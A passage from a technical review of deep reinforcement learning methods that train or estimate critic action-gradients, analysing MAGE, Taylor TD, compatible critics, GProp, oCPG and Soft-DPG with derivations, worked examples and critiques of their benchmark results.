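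The reviewers of D'Oro and Jaśkowski's paper also criticised the choice of tasks. Two considered the tasks relatively easy, and one noted that they left out Humanoid, a simulated human body that is much harder to control. Another said that the returns on Swimmer after 100,000 steps were too low to reflect meaningful performance. A lead on Swimmer at that point may therefore not mean much.

The results support a claim about sample efficiency, meaning how much an agent learns from a given number of real steps. They do not show that MAGE is better for a given amount of computation, because Dyna-TD3 could make about twice as many updates or train for about twice as many steps in the time MAGE takes to train.

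### Learned rewards, smaller models and the choice of λ

In the main experiments, the agent knew the reward function and could differentiate it exactly. This is a strong assumption, because the reward's slope is the only part of the gradient target that doesn't depend on the critic. D'Oro and Jaśkowski therefore repeated the comparison using a neural network that had learned the reward from observed values. MAGE's performance fell only slightly on Pusher and did not fall catastrophically on any of the six tasks.

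So MAGE's advantage does not come only from knowing the reward formula. A learned reward can have wrong slopes for the same reason a critic can, but these benchmarks test that only mildly, because their rewards are mostly smooth expressions such as a speed or a distance minus a penalty for large actions. The result is little evidence about sparse rewards like the one in Na and Lee's toy environment.

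Another experiment, run only on Pusher, tested smaller dynamics models. Using two networks, each with four layers of 256 units, did not hurt MAGE's performance, but using a single network with two such layers noticeably reduced its returns. This fits Heess and colleagues' finding that a crude model can be good enough when an algorithm differentiates through only one step of it.

However, the experiment measured returns, not the accuracy of the model's derivatives. One reviewer of D'Oro and Jaśkowski's paper had argued that the derivatives of a model trained on predictions are no more trustworthy than those of a critic trained on values, and the meta-review asked the paper to discuss this problem. Shrinking the network studies the problem indirectly, because a small model may be too simple to have the ripples that can make a larger model's Jacobian inaccurate.

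D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested sensitivity to λ on HalfCheetah at 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 1. The median return over five runs was higher than Dyna-TD3's for all four values. They had chosen 0.2 arbitrarily for the main comparison and thought that tuning λ for each task could improve the results.

The value term may need only a small weight, since λ = 0 failed on Pendulum and λ = 0.02 worked on HalfCheetah, although the two experiments used different tasks and base algorithms. A small weight could be enough because, if a critic can match both the value and the slope targets, that same critic gives zero loss for every λ above zero, and the weight affects only how training reaches it. At λ = 0, the loss no longer constrains the values. In practice, a critic never matches all its targets exactly, so λ also affects the final critic, and a very large λ would turn MAGE back into Dyna-TD3.

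### Long runs on HalfCheetah

D'Oro and Jaśkowski trained MAGE and Dyna-TD3 for three million steps on HalfCheetah to find out how good the policies eventually become. They compared the highest average returns with a published result for TD3.

| Algorithm | Steps, as listed in the MAGE paper | Runs | Highest average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 3 million | 5 | 9,661 ± 2,821 |
| Dyna-TD3 | 3 million | 5 | 8,373 ± 1,860 |
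| TD3 | 10 million | 10 | 9,637 ± 859 |

The MAGE paper concludes that MAGE matches the final performance of TD3 in less than a third of the steps. But the ten million steps listed for TD3 appear to be a mistake, because the original TD3 paper reports exactly the same mean and spread for this task after one million. If the TD3 result was taken from that paper, MAGE had three times as many steps as TD3, and the table gives no evidence that it reached this level sooner. The measure also favours longer runs, because more evaluations give more chances to record a high score.

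The differences in the table are small compared with the variation between runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the TD3 paper, MAGE's lead of 1,288 over Dyna-TD3 has a standard error of about 1,500. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2,300 to +4,900, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either method. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take more than 50 runs per method. The means of MAGE and TD3 differ by only 24, but the confidence interval for that difference extends about 3,500 in each direction, so their match is just as uncertain.

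The long runs therefore don't show that slope training leads to a better final policy. Slope training could plausibly help only early on, since slope targets supply information about nearby actions that a value-trained critic can gradually gather from more data. MAGE also had the largest spread of the three, which might mean some of its runs went badly, but five runs are too few to tell.

### Later reruns by other researchers

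Other researchers have since used MAGE as a baseline for their own methods, with less favourable results. Garibbo and colleagues ran it five times on each of six tasks and found that it did much worse than their method on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Hopper and Ant were not in the 2020 comparison. Debes and Tuytelaars retested MAGE in 2026, with ten runs per task, and found that it did about as well as their method without noise but much worse on some tasks with noise. Neither result is a neutral replication, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. The results also don't contradict the 2020 finding that MAGE learns at least as fast as Dyna-TD3, since both compare MAGE with newer methods that also train the critic on slopes.

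## Is it enough to match the direction of the slope?

Matching only the direction is not enough in general, because the slope's length affects both the actor's average update and the slope targets for earlier steps. Yet Garibbo and colleagues' method, Taylor TD-learning, outperformed MAGE and appears to match only the direction. Its derivation leads to a term that matches the whole slope, but the published algorithm replaces that term with a cosine similarity, which ignores length.

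### Averaging the update over nearby actions

Garibbo and colleagues did not set out to improve the critic's slopes. They wanted to reduce the variance of TD updates, meaning how much the updates differ from one random sample to the next. Some of this variance comes from the action. If noise ξ shifts the action from *a* to *a* + ξ, each draw of ξ gives the critic a different update. Averaging over all possible draws would remove this source of variance:

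$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\delta(s,a+\xi)\,\nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a+\xi)\big]$$

Standard TD learning estimates this average from samples. Taylor TD approximates it with a formula, which takes three steps to derive.

1. Replace each factor with its first-order expansion around *a*:

$$\delta(s,a+\xi) \approx \delta + \xi^\top\nabla_a\delta, \qquad \nabla_\phi Q_\phi(s,a+\xi) \approx \nabla_\phi Q_\phi + (\nabla_\phi\nabla_a Q_\phi)\,\xi$$

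2. Multiply the two expansions. Of the four products, two contain ξ once and average to zero, because the noise has mean zero. One product contains no noise, and the last contains $\xi\xi^\top$.
3. Average $\xi\xi^\top$, which gives the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is isotropic, with the same variance $\lambda_a$ in every action component and no correlation between them, this matrix is $\lambda_a$ times the identity.

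The result is

$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\big[\delta\,\nabla_\phi Q_\phi + \lambda_a\,(\nabla_\phi\nabla_a Q_\phi)\,\nabla_a\delta\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary TD update. In the second, $\nabla_a\delta$ is the gap between the gradient target and the critic's slope, and the matrix of second derivatives converts this gap into changes to the critic's weights. Computing the gap requires a differentiable model, as in MAGE. Garibbo and colleagues treat state noise the same way, which adds a third term, scaled by $\lambda_s$, for the critic's slope with respect to the state.

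The formula is an incomplete approximation even for small noise, because it omits two terms proportional to $\lambda_a$ that a second-order expansion would include. One contains the curvature of the TD error and the other contains the curvature of the critic. Reducing the noise shrinks these terms at the same rate as the slope term, so they become negligible only if the TD error and the critic are nearly linear in the action.

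### The same update from a Sobolev loss

Consider the squared Sobolev loss

$$L(\phi) = \tfrac12\,\delta^2 + \tfrac12\,\lambda_a\,\|\nabla_a\delta\|^2$$

and treat the TD target and its slope as constants, as MAGE does. Only the critic's current estimate then depends on φ, so $\nabla_\phi\delta = -\nabla_\phi Q_\phi$ and $\nabla_\phi\nabla_a\delta = -\nabla_\phi\nabla_a Q_\phi$. One step of gradient descent on this loss is exactly the Taylor TD update.

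The weight on the slopes is therefore the variance of the action noise, just as the weight in supervised Sobolev training corresponds to the variance of the input noise. Garibbo and colleagues arrived at nearly the same training signal as MAGE.

An appendix to the Taylor TD paper uses this squared loss in a regression test on inputs with 1 to 100 dimensions. One network learned from function values at randomly perturbed inputs, and another from the Taylor version, which includes the slopes. The Taylor version's advantage on 50 new inputs grew with the number of dimensions and was larger with 15 training samples than with more than 100. The test supports matching the whole slope, since the squared loss penalises errors in length as well as in direction.

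### What the cosine changes

In the pseudocode for Taylor TD, the slope term is the gradient of a cosine similarity. Write $g = \nabla_a Q_\phi$ for the critic's slope and $e = \nabla_a\delta$ for the slope of the TD error. The algorithm increases

$$\zeta_a = \frac{g\cdot e}{\|g\|\,\|e\|}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With *e* held constant, the derivative with respect to the critic's slope is

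$$\frac{\partial\zeta_a}{\partial g} = \frac{e_\perp}{\|g\|\,\|e\|}$$

where $e_\perp$ is the part of *e* at right angles to *g*. The cosine thus rotates the critic's slope towards the target slope but does nothing to lengthen or shorten it. If the critic's slope already points the right way but is only a tenth of the correct length, the slope term contributes nothing.

With a single action dimension, there is no direction at right angles to the slope, so the cosine's gradient is zero everywhere. In the linear-quadratic example, the critic's slope is +0.2 and the target slope is −0.45. The TD error's slope is therefore −0.65, and the cosine is −1, the worst possible score. But a small change to the critic's slope leaves the cosine at −1, so the term gives no correction. Schramm and colleagues reduced both value and slope errors in a one-dimensional problem by adding squared slope terms to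 the loss, which a true cosine in the action could not have done.

However, another appendix to the Taylor TD paper explains how to program the update, and its loss differs from the pseudocode in one important detail. It treats the two lengths in the denominator as constants. The derivative is then

$$\frac{e}{\|g\|\,\|e\|}$$

which keeps the part of *e* that lies along *g*. This version does correct the slope's length, and it also works with one action dimension.

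Suppose the action has two components and the critic is linear in them, $Q_\phi(a) = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, with slope g = (2, 0). The target slope is (5, 4), so e = (3, 4), which has length 5. The table shows what each slope term would do with $\lambda_a = 1$ and no value term.

| Slope term | Push on the critic's slope | Slope after many small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product (the derived update) | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
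| Cosine, lengths differentiated (the pseudocode) | (0, 0.4) | (1.56, 1.25) |
| Cosine, lengths held constant (the appendix) | (0.3, 0.4) | Close to (5, 4) |

The true cosine points the slope in the right direction but leaves its length at 2, less than a third of the correct 6.4. With constant lengths, the slope moves straight towards the target, but the push does not weaken as the error shrinks, so the slope hovers around the target instead of settling on it.

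The version with constant lengths is close to MAGE. MAGE's loss contains the length of *e*, so it pushes the slope by $e/\|e\|$ if we again ignore the Huber smoothing. Also dividing by $\|g\|$ only changes the weight, making it larger where the critic is flat and smaller where it is steep.

The experiments probably used constant lengths. Garibbo and colleagues chose $\lambda_a$ by a grid search on Pendulum, which has a single action dimension, so changing $\lambda_a$ would have had no effect with a true cosine. If the lengths were constant, the results are not evidence that matching the direction is enough.

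### Why the length matters

In a single state, a slope with the right direction but the wrong length still points uphill and changes only the size of the actor's step. But the actor's update is an average over many states, so the length of each slope determines how much that state counts. Suppose one actor weight sets the action in two equally common states, whose true slopes are +3 and −1. Their average is +1, so the weight should rise. A critic with slopes of +1 and −1.5 has the right direction in both states, but its average is −0.25, so the weight falls.

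Bootstrapping can also turn an error in length into an error in direction. In the linear-quadratic example, the gradient target was −0.45, the sum of the reward's slope of +1 and a future term of −1.45. If the value gradient at the next state had the right sign but half the correct length, the future term would be about −0.73 and the target about +0.27, so the previous action would get a slope with the wrong sign. The value term in the loss still trains the length indirectly, but the ripple example showed that this can be unreliable.

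Large slopes can still dominate training, but their influence can be limited without ignoring length. *CACTO-SL* (2023), which gets state-gradients from trajectory optimisation, applies a symmetric logarithm in the gradient part of the loss to handle discontinuities in the value, near which a network's slopes can become very large. A function of this kind, such as sign(x) ln(1 + |x|), turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9. Because the logarithm gives different outputs for different slopes, the loss is still zero only when the slopes match exactly. In their rerun of MAGE, Debes and Tuytelaars used Huber losses for both terms, with a weight of 5 on the slopes. These losses also take length into account.

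### Does the update have lower variance?

The theoretical case for lower variance rests on the law of total variance. If Δ is the update from one randomly perturbed action, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_\xi(\Delta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}_\xi(\Delta)\big]$$

The last term is the variance that remains after exact averaging over the noise. The other term cannot be negative, so averaging never increases the variance. The theorem covers the exact average, which the Taylor formula only approximates.

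Garibbo and colleagues therefore measured the variance on six simulated control tasks. They held the policy and critic fixed, computed both kinds of update at the same states drawn from the buffer, and summed the variances over all the critic's weights. Over ten runs, the Taylor updates had lower variance on every task except Pendulum, which has only four state and action dimensions in total. On HalfCheetah, their variance was also lower before training began, after 5,000 steps and after 50,000 steps.

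Low variance does not by itself explain why the slope term would help. An ordinary update at the policy's own action, like those of Dyna-TD3, contains no action noise either, but it gives no information about neighbouring actions. Variance also depends on scale, since halving every update would quarter the variance without making the updates more informative.

### Stability with a linear critic

Adding a term to TD learning could make it diverge. Garibbo and colleagues address this for a fixed policy and a linear critic, $Q_\phi(s,a) = \phi^\top x(s,a)$, where *x* is a vector of features. Writing *x′* for the features at the next step, they show that the expected update multiplies the weights by $I - \alpha(A + \lambda_a\tilde A)$ and adds a constant, with

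$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[x(x-\gamma x')^\top\big], \qquad \tilde A = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_a x)^\top(\nabla_a x - \gamma\nabla_a x')\big]$$

Learning is stable for small α if $A + \lambda_a\tilde A$ is positive definite. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in the 1990s that *A*, the matrix from ordinary TD learning, is positive definite. The proof that $\tilde A$ is also positive definite assumes that $s' = s + \Delta t\, f(s,a)$ with a small time step Δt. One action then barely changes the next state, so $\nabla_a x'$ is small compared with $\nabla_a x$.

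The proof includes the claim that $\tilde A$ itself is positive semidefinite, which is false if a feature depends only on the state. With the features *a* and *s*, the action changes *s* at the next step but not at the current one, and some weight vectors violate the condition however small Δt is. The conclusion still holds when *A* is strictly positive definite, because the violation shrinks with the square of Δt.

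The theorem's assumptions don't hold for the full algorithm, TaTD3. Its critics are neural networks, its policy changes, and its slope term is normalised, whereas the proof covers the plain dot product. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result also requires states drawn from the policy's own distribution, but TaTD3 draws them from a replay buffer.

### The TaTD3 benchmarks

TaTD3 combines Taylor TD with TD3. It trains its critics on imagined transitions, with the same ensemble size and number of updates as MAGE, and also learns the reward function. The slope weight $\lambda_a$ was 0.06 on Hopper and Ant and 0.25 on the other four tasks. Runs lasted 150,000 steps on most tasks.

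Garibbo and colleagues compared TaTD3 with MAGE, Dyna-TD3, ordinary SAC and MBPO, which trains SAC on imagined transitions. TaTD3 did at least as well as all four on all six tasks, and much better than MBPO on Humanoid. The paper shows the returns only as learning curves. TaTD3's large lead over MAGE on three tasks could have several causes, including the extra state term, the different weighting and the tuning of $\lambda_a$ for individual tasks.

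A second comparison provides the value-only baseline that the MAGE experiments lacked. Sample-based Expected-TD3 uses the same kind of model, but instead of using slope terms, it draws ten perturbations of the state and ten of the action at each update and trains on the resulting TD errors. TaTD3 did better on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and especially Humanoid, and the two differed least on Pendulum. This would make sense if slopes help most when there are many action dimensions, because ten random actions cannot cover every direction in a large action space.

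The sampling baseline did far better than Dyna-TD3, so much of the benefit of slope training over Dyna-TD3 may come from learning anything at all about nearby actions, which sampling can also provide. Garibbo and colleagues matched the variance of the samples to $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_s$, but the match is not exact because normalising the slope term changes its effective weight. At $\lambda_a = 0.25$, the sampled actions also have a standard deviation of 0.5, five times MAGE's exploration noise. The baseline may have had to rely on model predictions for unfamiliar actions, while TaTD3 evaluates the model much closer to the policy's own action.

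The extra computation was modest. The table gives the training times that Garibbo and colleagues measured, with the same GPU for each comparison.

| Task | Steps | Ordinary TD | Taylor TD | MAGE | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 24 s | 38 s | 36 s | 52 s |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 50 s | 68 s | 63 s | 133 s |
| Humanoid | 1,000 | 94 s | 117 s | 127 s | 235 s |

Taylor TD took 58% longer than ordinary TD on Pendulum but only 24% longer on Humanoid. MAGE's overhead was between 26% and 50%, less than the doubling that D'Oro and Jaśkowski reported.

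### Cosine or dot product, and the state term

Garibbo and colleagues tested the cosine by replacing it with the plain dot product on two tasks, with five runs each, and the cosine version did better on both. If the cosine used constant lengths, both versions corrected the length and differed only in how strongly they weighted each error, so the result would not show that matching the direction is better than matching the whole slope. The dot product gives large slope errors more influence, and a smaller $\lambda_a$ might have compensated for this. The paper does not mention tuning $\lambda_a$ separately for the dot product.

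The other ablation removed the state term and kept the action term, again on two tasks with five runs each. Including the state term seemed to improve performance on both. This is surprising because the listed value of its weight, $\lambda_s$, is only 0.00001, between 6,000 and 25,000 times smaller than $\lambda_a$. Garibbo and colleagues caution that the two weights are hard to compare because states and actions have different distributions. They did not test a version with only the state term, so the ablation does not show how much the action term contributes.

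## Can the actor get a usable slope without a model of the environment?

Without a model, the actor can still get a slope that works well enough to learn good policies on standard benchmarks. The agent has no dynamics model to differentiate, so it has to infer the slope from the outcomes of actions it has tried. Model-free methods therefore depend on exploration noise, which makes the agent try actions on either side of the one its policy recommends. The differences in outcome provide information about the slope.

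The actor can also manage with slopes that are wrong in individual states, provided that the errors cancel in its update.

### Compatible critics

A critic is compatible with a policy if the actor can use the critic's slope instead of the true one and still get the exact policy gradient. Silver and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough. The first ties the critic's slope to the actor's Jacobian:

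$$\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)} = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)^{\top} w$$

Here *w* is the critic's weight vector, with one entry for each weight of the actor. The second condition is that *w* minimises the mean squared slope error,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big\|\nabla_a Q_w(s,a) - \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big\|^2_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

The proof is short. At the minimum, the derivative of this error with respect to *w* is zero. By the first condition, the derivative of the critic's slope with respect to *w* is the actor's Jacobian, so

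$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\big(\nabla_a Q_w(s,a) - \nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big] = 0$$

Moving the second term to the other side gives two equal policy gradients, one with the critic's slope and one with the true slope.

Suppose an actor has a single weight, $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta s$, and visits the states 1 and 2 equally often. Its Jacobian is *s*. If the true slopes are +3 and −1, the policy gradient is (1 × 3 − 2 × 1)/2 = 0.5. The compatible critic's slope has the form *ws*, and the least-squares fit is *w* = 0.2, which gives slopes of +0.2 and +0.4. Both are badly wrong, and the second has the wrong sign, but they produce the same policy gradient, (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4)/2 = 0.5.

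Silver and colleagues construct a critic that meets the first condition for any policy:

$$Q_w(s,a) = \big(a-\pi_\theta(s)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)^{\top} w + V(s)$$

V can be any function of the state, including a neural network. The critic is linear in the action, so its values are useless for actions far from the policy's, but the actor uses only the slope at the policy's action.

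The second condition is harder to meet because it refers to the true slope, which is difficult to sample without bias. Silver and colleagues therefore learn *w* from TD errors in the value in their algorithm COPDAC-Q, and they acknowledge that this does not exactly satisfy the condition.

An ordinary deep critic violates both conditions. It has its own weights, and its slope isn't tied to the actor's Jacobian, so its slope errors won't necessarily cancel. It is also trained on the TD loss, which doesn't minimise the slope error.

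A compatible critic for a deep actor is possible but awkward. Silver and colleagues built one for a simulated octopus arm with 50 state variables and 20 action dimensions, and all ten training runs reached a good solution. Their actor had eight hidden units and fewer than 600 weights. A typical TD3 actor has about 70,000 weights, so *w* would need about 70,000 entries, all learned from noisy TD errors. The features that *w* multiplies also change whenever the actor changes.

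Exact compatibility is not always worth having, either. Silver and colleagues note that in the corresponding theory for stochastic policies, an algorithm that meets both conditions exactly is equivalent to one with no critic.

### GProp and its deviator network

In *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015) set out to estimate the slope directly and to free the critic from the actor's internal structure. Their algorithm, GProp, has an actor, a critic and a third network called the deviator, which outputs a vector *G(s)* that estimates the action-gradient at the policy's action. One step of training works as follows.

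1. The agent adds Gaussian noise ξ to the policy's action, carries out $\pi_\theta(s) + \xi$, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm computes a TD error that also subtracts the effect that the deviator expects the noise to have:

$$\delta_\xi = r + \gamma\,Q_\phi(s',\pi_\theta(s')) - Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s)) - G(s)\cdot\xi$$

3. The critic's weights move so as to reduce this error.
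4. The deviator's weights move so as to push its output in the direction $\delta_\xi\,\xi$.
5. The actor's weights move along the actor's Jacobian multiplied by *G(s)*.

The linear-quadratic example shows why step 4 works. At s = 1 the policy's action is −0.5, the true value is −1.613 and the true slope is −0.45. Suppose that the critic's value is exact but the deviator's estimate of the slope is +0.2. Two equally likely noise values have these effects:

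| Noise ξ | TD target | Error $\delta_\xi$ | Push on the slope, $\delta_\xi\,\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −1.683 | −0.090 | −0.0090 |
| −0.1 | −1.592 | +0.041 | −0.0041 |

Both pushes lower the estimate towards the true slope. Their average is −0.0065, which is the noise variance (0.01) times the true slope (−0.45) minus the estimate (+0.2), or 0.01 × (−0.65). The algorithm never needs the dynamics Jacobian because the observed rewards and next states reflect the effect of the changed action.

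In general, if σ² is the noise variance and the critic's values are exact, the average push is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\delta_\xi\,\xi] = \sigma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,\pi_\theta(s)+\xi)\big] - G(s)\Big)$$

The deviator therefore learns the average slope over the range of the noise. The same identity explains why COPDAC-Q can work even though it fits values. If the noise were the same size in every state, a least-squares fit of its critic to the true values would also be a least-squares fit to these averaged slopes, though bootstrapped targets make the equivalence inexact.

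Smaller exploration noise gives a sharper estimate of the slope but slows learning. The deviator's training signal shrinks with the noise variance σ², so, as Balduzzi and Ghifary point out, the deviator barely learns when the noise is tiny. Other randomness also becomes more of a problem. If chance events move the TD target by about 1 and the exploration noise is 0.1, the slope estimate from one transition is off by about 10. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes some 10,000 transitions, although a network can pool them across similar states.

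Balduzzi and Ghifary also offer a theorem that GProp is compatible when its networks consist of linear and rectified linear units. They treat each unit of the actor as a small actor and show that the deviator's output has the required form when rewritten in terms of that unit's weights. For the second condition, they argue that minimising the error over the deviator's weights also minimises it over the rewritten ones. This does not follow in general. In their simplest model, the deviator learns a single number, whereas the compatible slope has one adjustable number per weight of the unit, so the best value of the single number need not minimise the error over all the adjustable ones. The case for GProp therefore depends mostly on its experiments.

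### The bandit and octopus-arm experiments

Balduzzi and Ghifary designed their first test to measure slope accuracy. They used two robotics datasets, SARCOS and Barrett, which record the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints along with the seven torques that produced the motion. They turned each record into a one-step problem, called a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees the 21 measurements and chooses seven torques. Its reward is minus the squared distance between its torques and the recorded ones. From this reward, the agent can work out how far off its torques are but not in which direction, which the slope of the reward would show.

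The table gives mean squared errors, normalised as in the paper. The supervised network has the same architecture as the actor but learns from the correct torques.

| Measure | SARCOS | Barrett |
|---|---|---|
| Torque error, GProp | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Torque error, supervised network | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Slope error, GProp | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Slope error, COPDAC-Q | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The squared error of GProp's slopes was at most one-sixth of COPDAC-Q's on SARCOS and one-fourteenth on Barrett. GProp's torque errors were two to three times those of the supervised network, which is impressive given that it receives one number per trial instead of seven.

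The test favours GProp in two ways, however. It has no next state, so the target is a real reward rather than a bootstrapped estimate. The reward is also exactly quadratic, and the average slope of a quadratic over symmetric noise equals the slope at the centre. Large noise therefore does not reduce accuracy here, so Balduzzi and Ghifary could safely start with a variance of 1.0 and reduce it to 0.1.

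The octopus arm tests the algorithm on a sequential task in which the agent must hit a target with a six-segment arm within 300 steps. Over ten runs, GProp settled within about 170,000 training steps on policies that hit the target in fewer than 50 steps on average. It learned faster than COPDAC-Q and reached a better solution, even though Balduzzi and Ghifary tried several architectures for COPDAC-Q and gave it a replay buffer and target networks too.

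The noise variance in this task never fell below 0.3 (a standard deviation of 0.55), while each muscle's activation ranges only from 0 to 1. So the deviator was estimating an average slope over most of the action range, which was evidently good enough.

Neither experiment compares GProp with an algorithm that differentiates an ordinary deep critic, as DDPG does, so the results show that a deviator beats COPDAC-Q's critic but not whether it beats the derivative of an ordinary critic. Balduzzi and Ghifary call differentiating the critic perhaps the most natural approach and object only that it lacks guarantees. The deviator's output also need not be the gradient of any function.

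### oCPG and slopes from value differences

Saglam and Kalogerias keep the ordinary critic but never differentiate it. Their algorithm, off-policy Compatible Policy Gradient (oCPG), is TD3 with a different actor update. It draws a random vector *u* from a standard Gaussian distribution, asks the critic for the value of a slightly shifted action, and forms the estimate

$$\hat g(s) = \frac{Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s)+\mu u) - Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))}{\mu}\;u$$

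where μ sets the size of the shift. If the shifted action has a higher value, the estimate points towards it, and if it has a lower value, the estimate points away. The actor's Jacobian multiplies $\hat g(s)$ just as it would multiply the critic's slope. Optimisation researchers call such methods zeroth-order because they use only values of a function, never its derivatives.

The average estimate over many draws of *u* equals the slope of a smoothed critic, whose value at each action is a Gaussian-weighted average of the original critic's values around that action. Subtracting the value doesn't affect this average because *u* has mean zero, but it makes individual estimates much less noisy. With a value of 100 and μ = 0.1, an estimate without the subtraction would contain a random term of 1,000 times *u*.

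The error bound applies to the average over draws. Let ε be the critic's root-mean-square value error at the shifted actions, and let *G* be a limit on the curvature of the true action-value. With *m* action dimensions, and *L* again limiting how fast the action changes with the actor's weights, the error in the policy gradient is at most

$$\frac{L\sqrt{m}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu} + G\mu\right)$$

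The first term comes from using the critic's value in place of the true value. The error in the critic's value is divided by μ, so small shifts magnify it. The second term comes from smoothing, since the average slope around an action can differ from the slope at that action, especially when the average covers a wider range.

For a fixed ε, the best shift balances the two terms. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $-\varepsilon/\mu^2 + G = 0$, and therefore

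$$\mu^* = \sqrt{\varepsilon/G}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu^*} + G\mu^* = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon G}$$

The critic with the small ripple, whose slope at a = 0 was wrong by 2, has a root-mean-square value error of about 0.007. The true action-value has a curvature of 2, so the best shift is √(0.007/2), or about 0.06. The table shows the bracket for several shifts.

| Shift μ | ε/μ | Gμ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
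| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Even the weakest of these guarantees allows less error than differentiating the critic does. The shifts are longer than the ripples, so the ripples average out.

As with the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, the bound shrinks only with the square root of the value error. But the curvature limit *G* here applies only to the true action-value, so the critic can be arbitrarily jagged. Kinks in the true action-value are still a problem.

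Saglam and Kalogerias tried shifts μ of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 and 0.125. The two largest worked about equally well, and the results got worse as μ decreased below 0.1. They conclude that the critic's values were not accurate enough for smaller shifts, which is consistent with the term ε/μ. They used 0.1 for every task, which is also the standard deviation of the exploration noise. Using the same shift for every task is easier to justify because multiplying all rewards by a constant scales ε and *G* equally and leaves the best shift unchanged.

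### What oCPG gains and what it costs

The benchmark covers six simulated robots with ten runs each. The table gives the average return over the last 50 evaluations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | TD3 | SAC | oCPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,225 ± 835 | 3,946 ± 673 | 5,285 ± 413 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,745 ± 672 | 6,074 ± 406 | 7,957 ± 1,178 |
| Hopper | 3,620 ± 137 | 3,585 ± 187 | 3,688 ± 118 |
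| Humanoid | 5,290 ± 149 | 5,568 ± 141 | 5,348 ± 109 |
| Swimmer | 60 ± 9 | 58 ± 11 | 123 ± 59 |
| Walker2d | 4,842 ± 724 | 4,725 ± 493 | 4,954 ± 298 |

Saglam and Kalogerias report a statistically significant advantage for oCPG on three of the six tasks. On Swimmer, oCPG doubled TD3's return, though the runs varied widely and some got stuck at low returns. The differences on Hopper and Walker2d were about 2%.

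Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the improvement to the new gradient estimate because, they say, everything else matches TD3. But they list a learning rate of 0.00005 for oCPG's actor and 0.0003 for all other networks. A slower actor gives the critic more time to catch up, so the learning rate could explain part of the gain. Running TD3 with the lower actor learning rate would show whether it does. Saglam and Kalogerias also don't measure slope errors, and say only that oCPG's policy gradients may be more accurate.

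One drawback of the method is its high variance. Suppose that the critic is linear over the distance of the shift and has slope *g*. A single draw then gives the estimate $(u\cdot g)\,u$, which never points downhill but usually points in a direction far from that of *g*. Its mean squared error is $(m+1)\|g\|^2$, where *m* is the number of action dimensions. For Humanoid, which has 17, the typical error is more than four times the length of the slope. Reducing the error to a tenth of the slope's length would require averaging 1,800 draws. Differentiating the critic gives all 17 components at once, without this sampling noise.

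The actor averages over a batch of 256 states, which removes some of the noise, but oCPG still learned more slowly than TD3 on Humanoid. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute this to the critic, which has 393 inputs but only 256 units per hidden layer, and expect a larger network to help. The number of action dimensions is another plausible cause.

The other drawback is that the critic's values must be accurate around the policy's action. Saglam and Kalogerias tested this indirectly by corrupting the rewards. In one version the agent saw the true reward only half the time and zero otherwise, in another every reward arrived ten steps late, and in a third they added random noise. The changes had little effect on the final performance of TD3 and SAC. They noticeably slowed oCPG, though it still reached higher returns eventually. The slowdown fits the bound, in which a value error carries directly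 into the slope estimate.

### Smoothed action-values and Soft-DPG

oCPG smooths a critic after training it. Smoothing can also be part of what the critic learns. Nachum and colleagues took this route in 2018 with smoothed action-values, which Na and Lee describe as a way to train Gaussian policies. The smoothed value of an action is the average of the ordinary values around it:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a+\xi)\big]$$

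If ξ has the same distribution as the policy's randomness, the slope of $\tilde Q$ shows how to move the policy's mean, and its curvature shows whether to make the policy more or less random. The actor still has to differentiate a learned critic, but the function the critic learns has no sharp corners.

Na and Lee's Soft-DPG, from May 2026, avoids the derivative as well. It puts the noise into the Bellman equation:

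$$Q_\sigma(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\xi}\big[Q_\sigma(s',\pi_\theta(s')+\xi)\big]$$

The actor then uses only values at perturbed actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\xi\;Q_\sigma(s,\pi_\theta(s)+\xi)\right]$$

$Q_\sigma$ is the action-value of a policy that always adds this noise, and the update is the stochastic policy gradient for that policy. Soft-DPG therefore loses the low variance that made the deterministic gradient attractive. The published algorithm also lacks oCPG's subtraction, although it can average over several noise samples.

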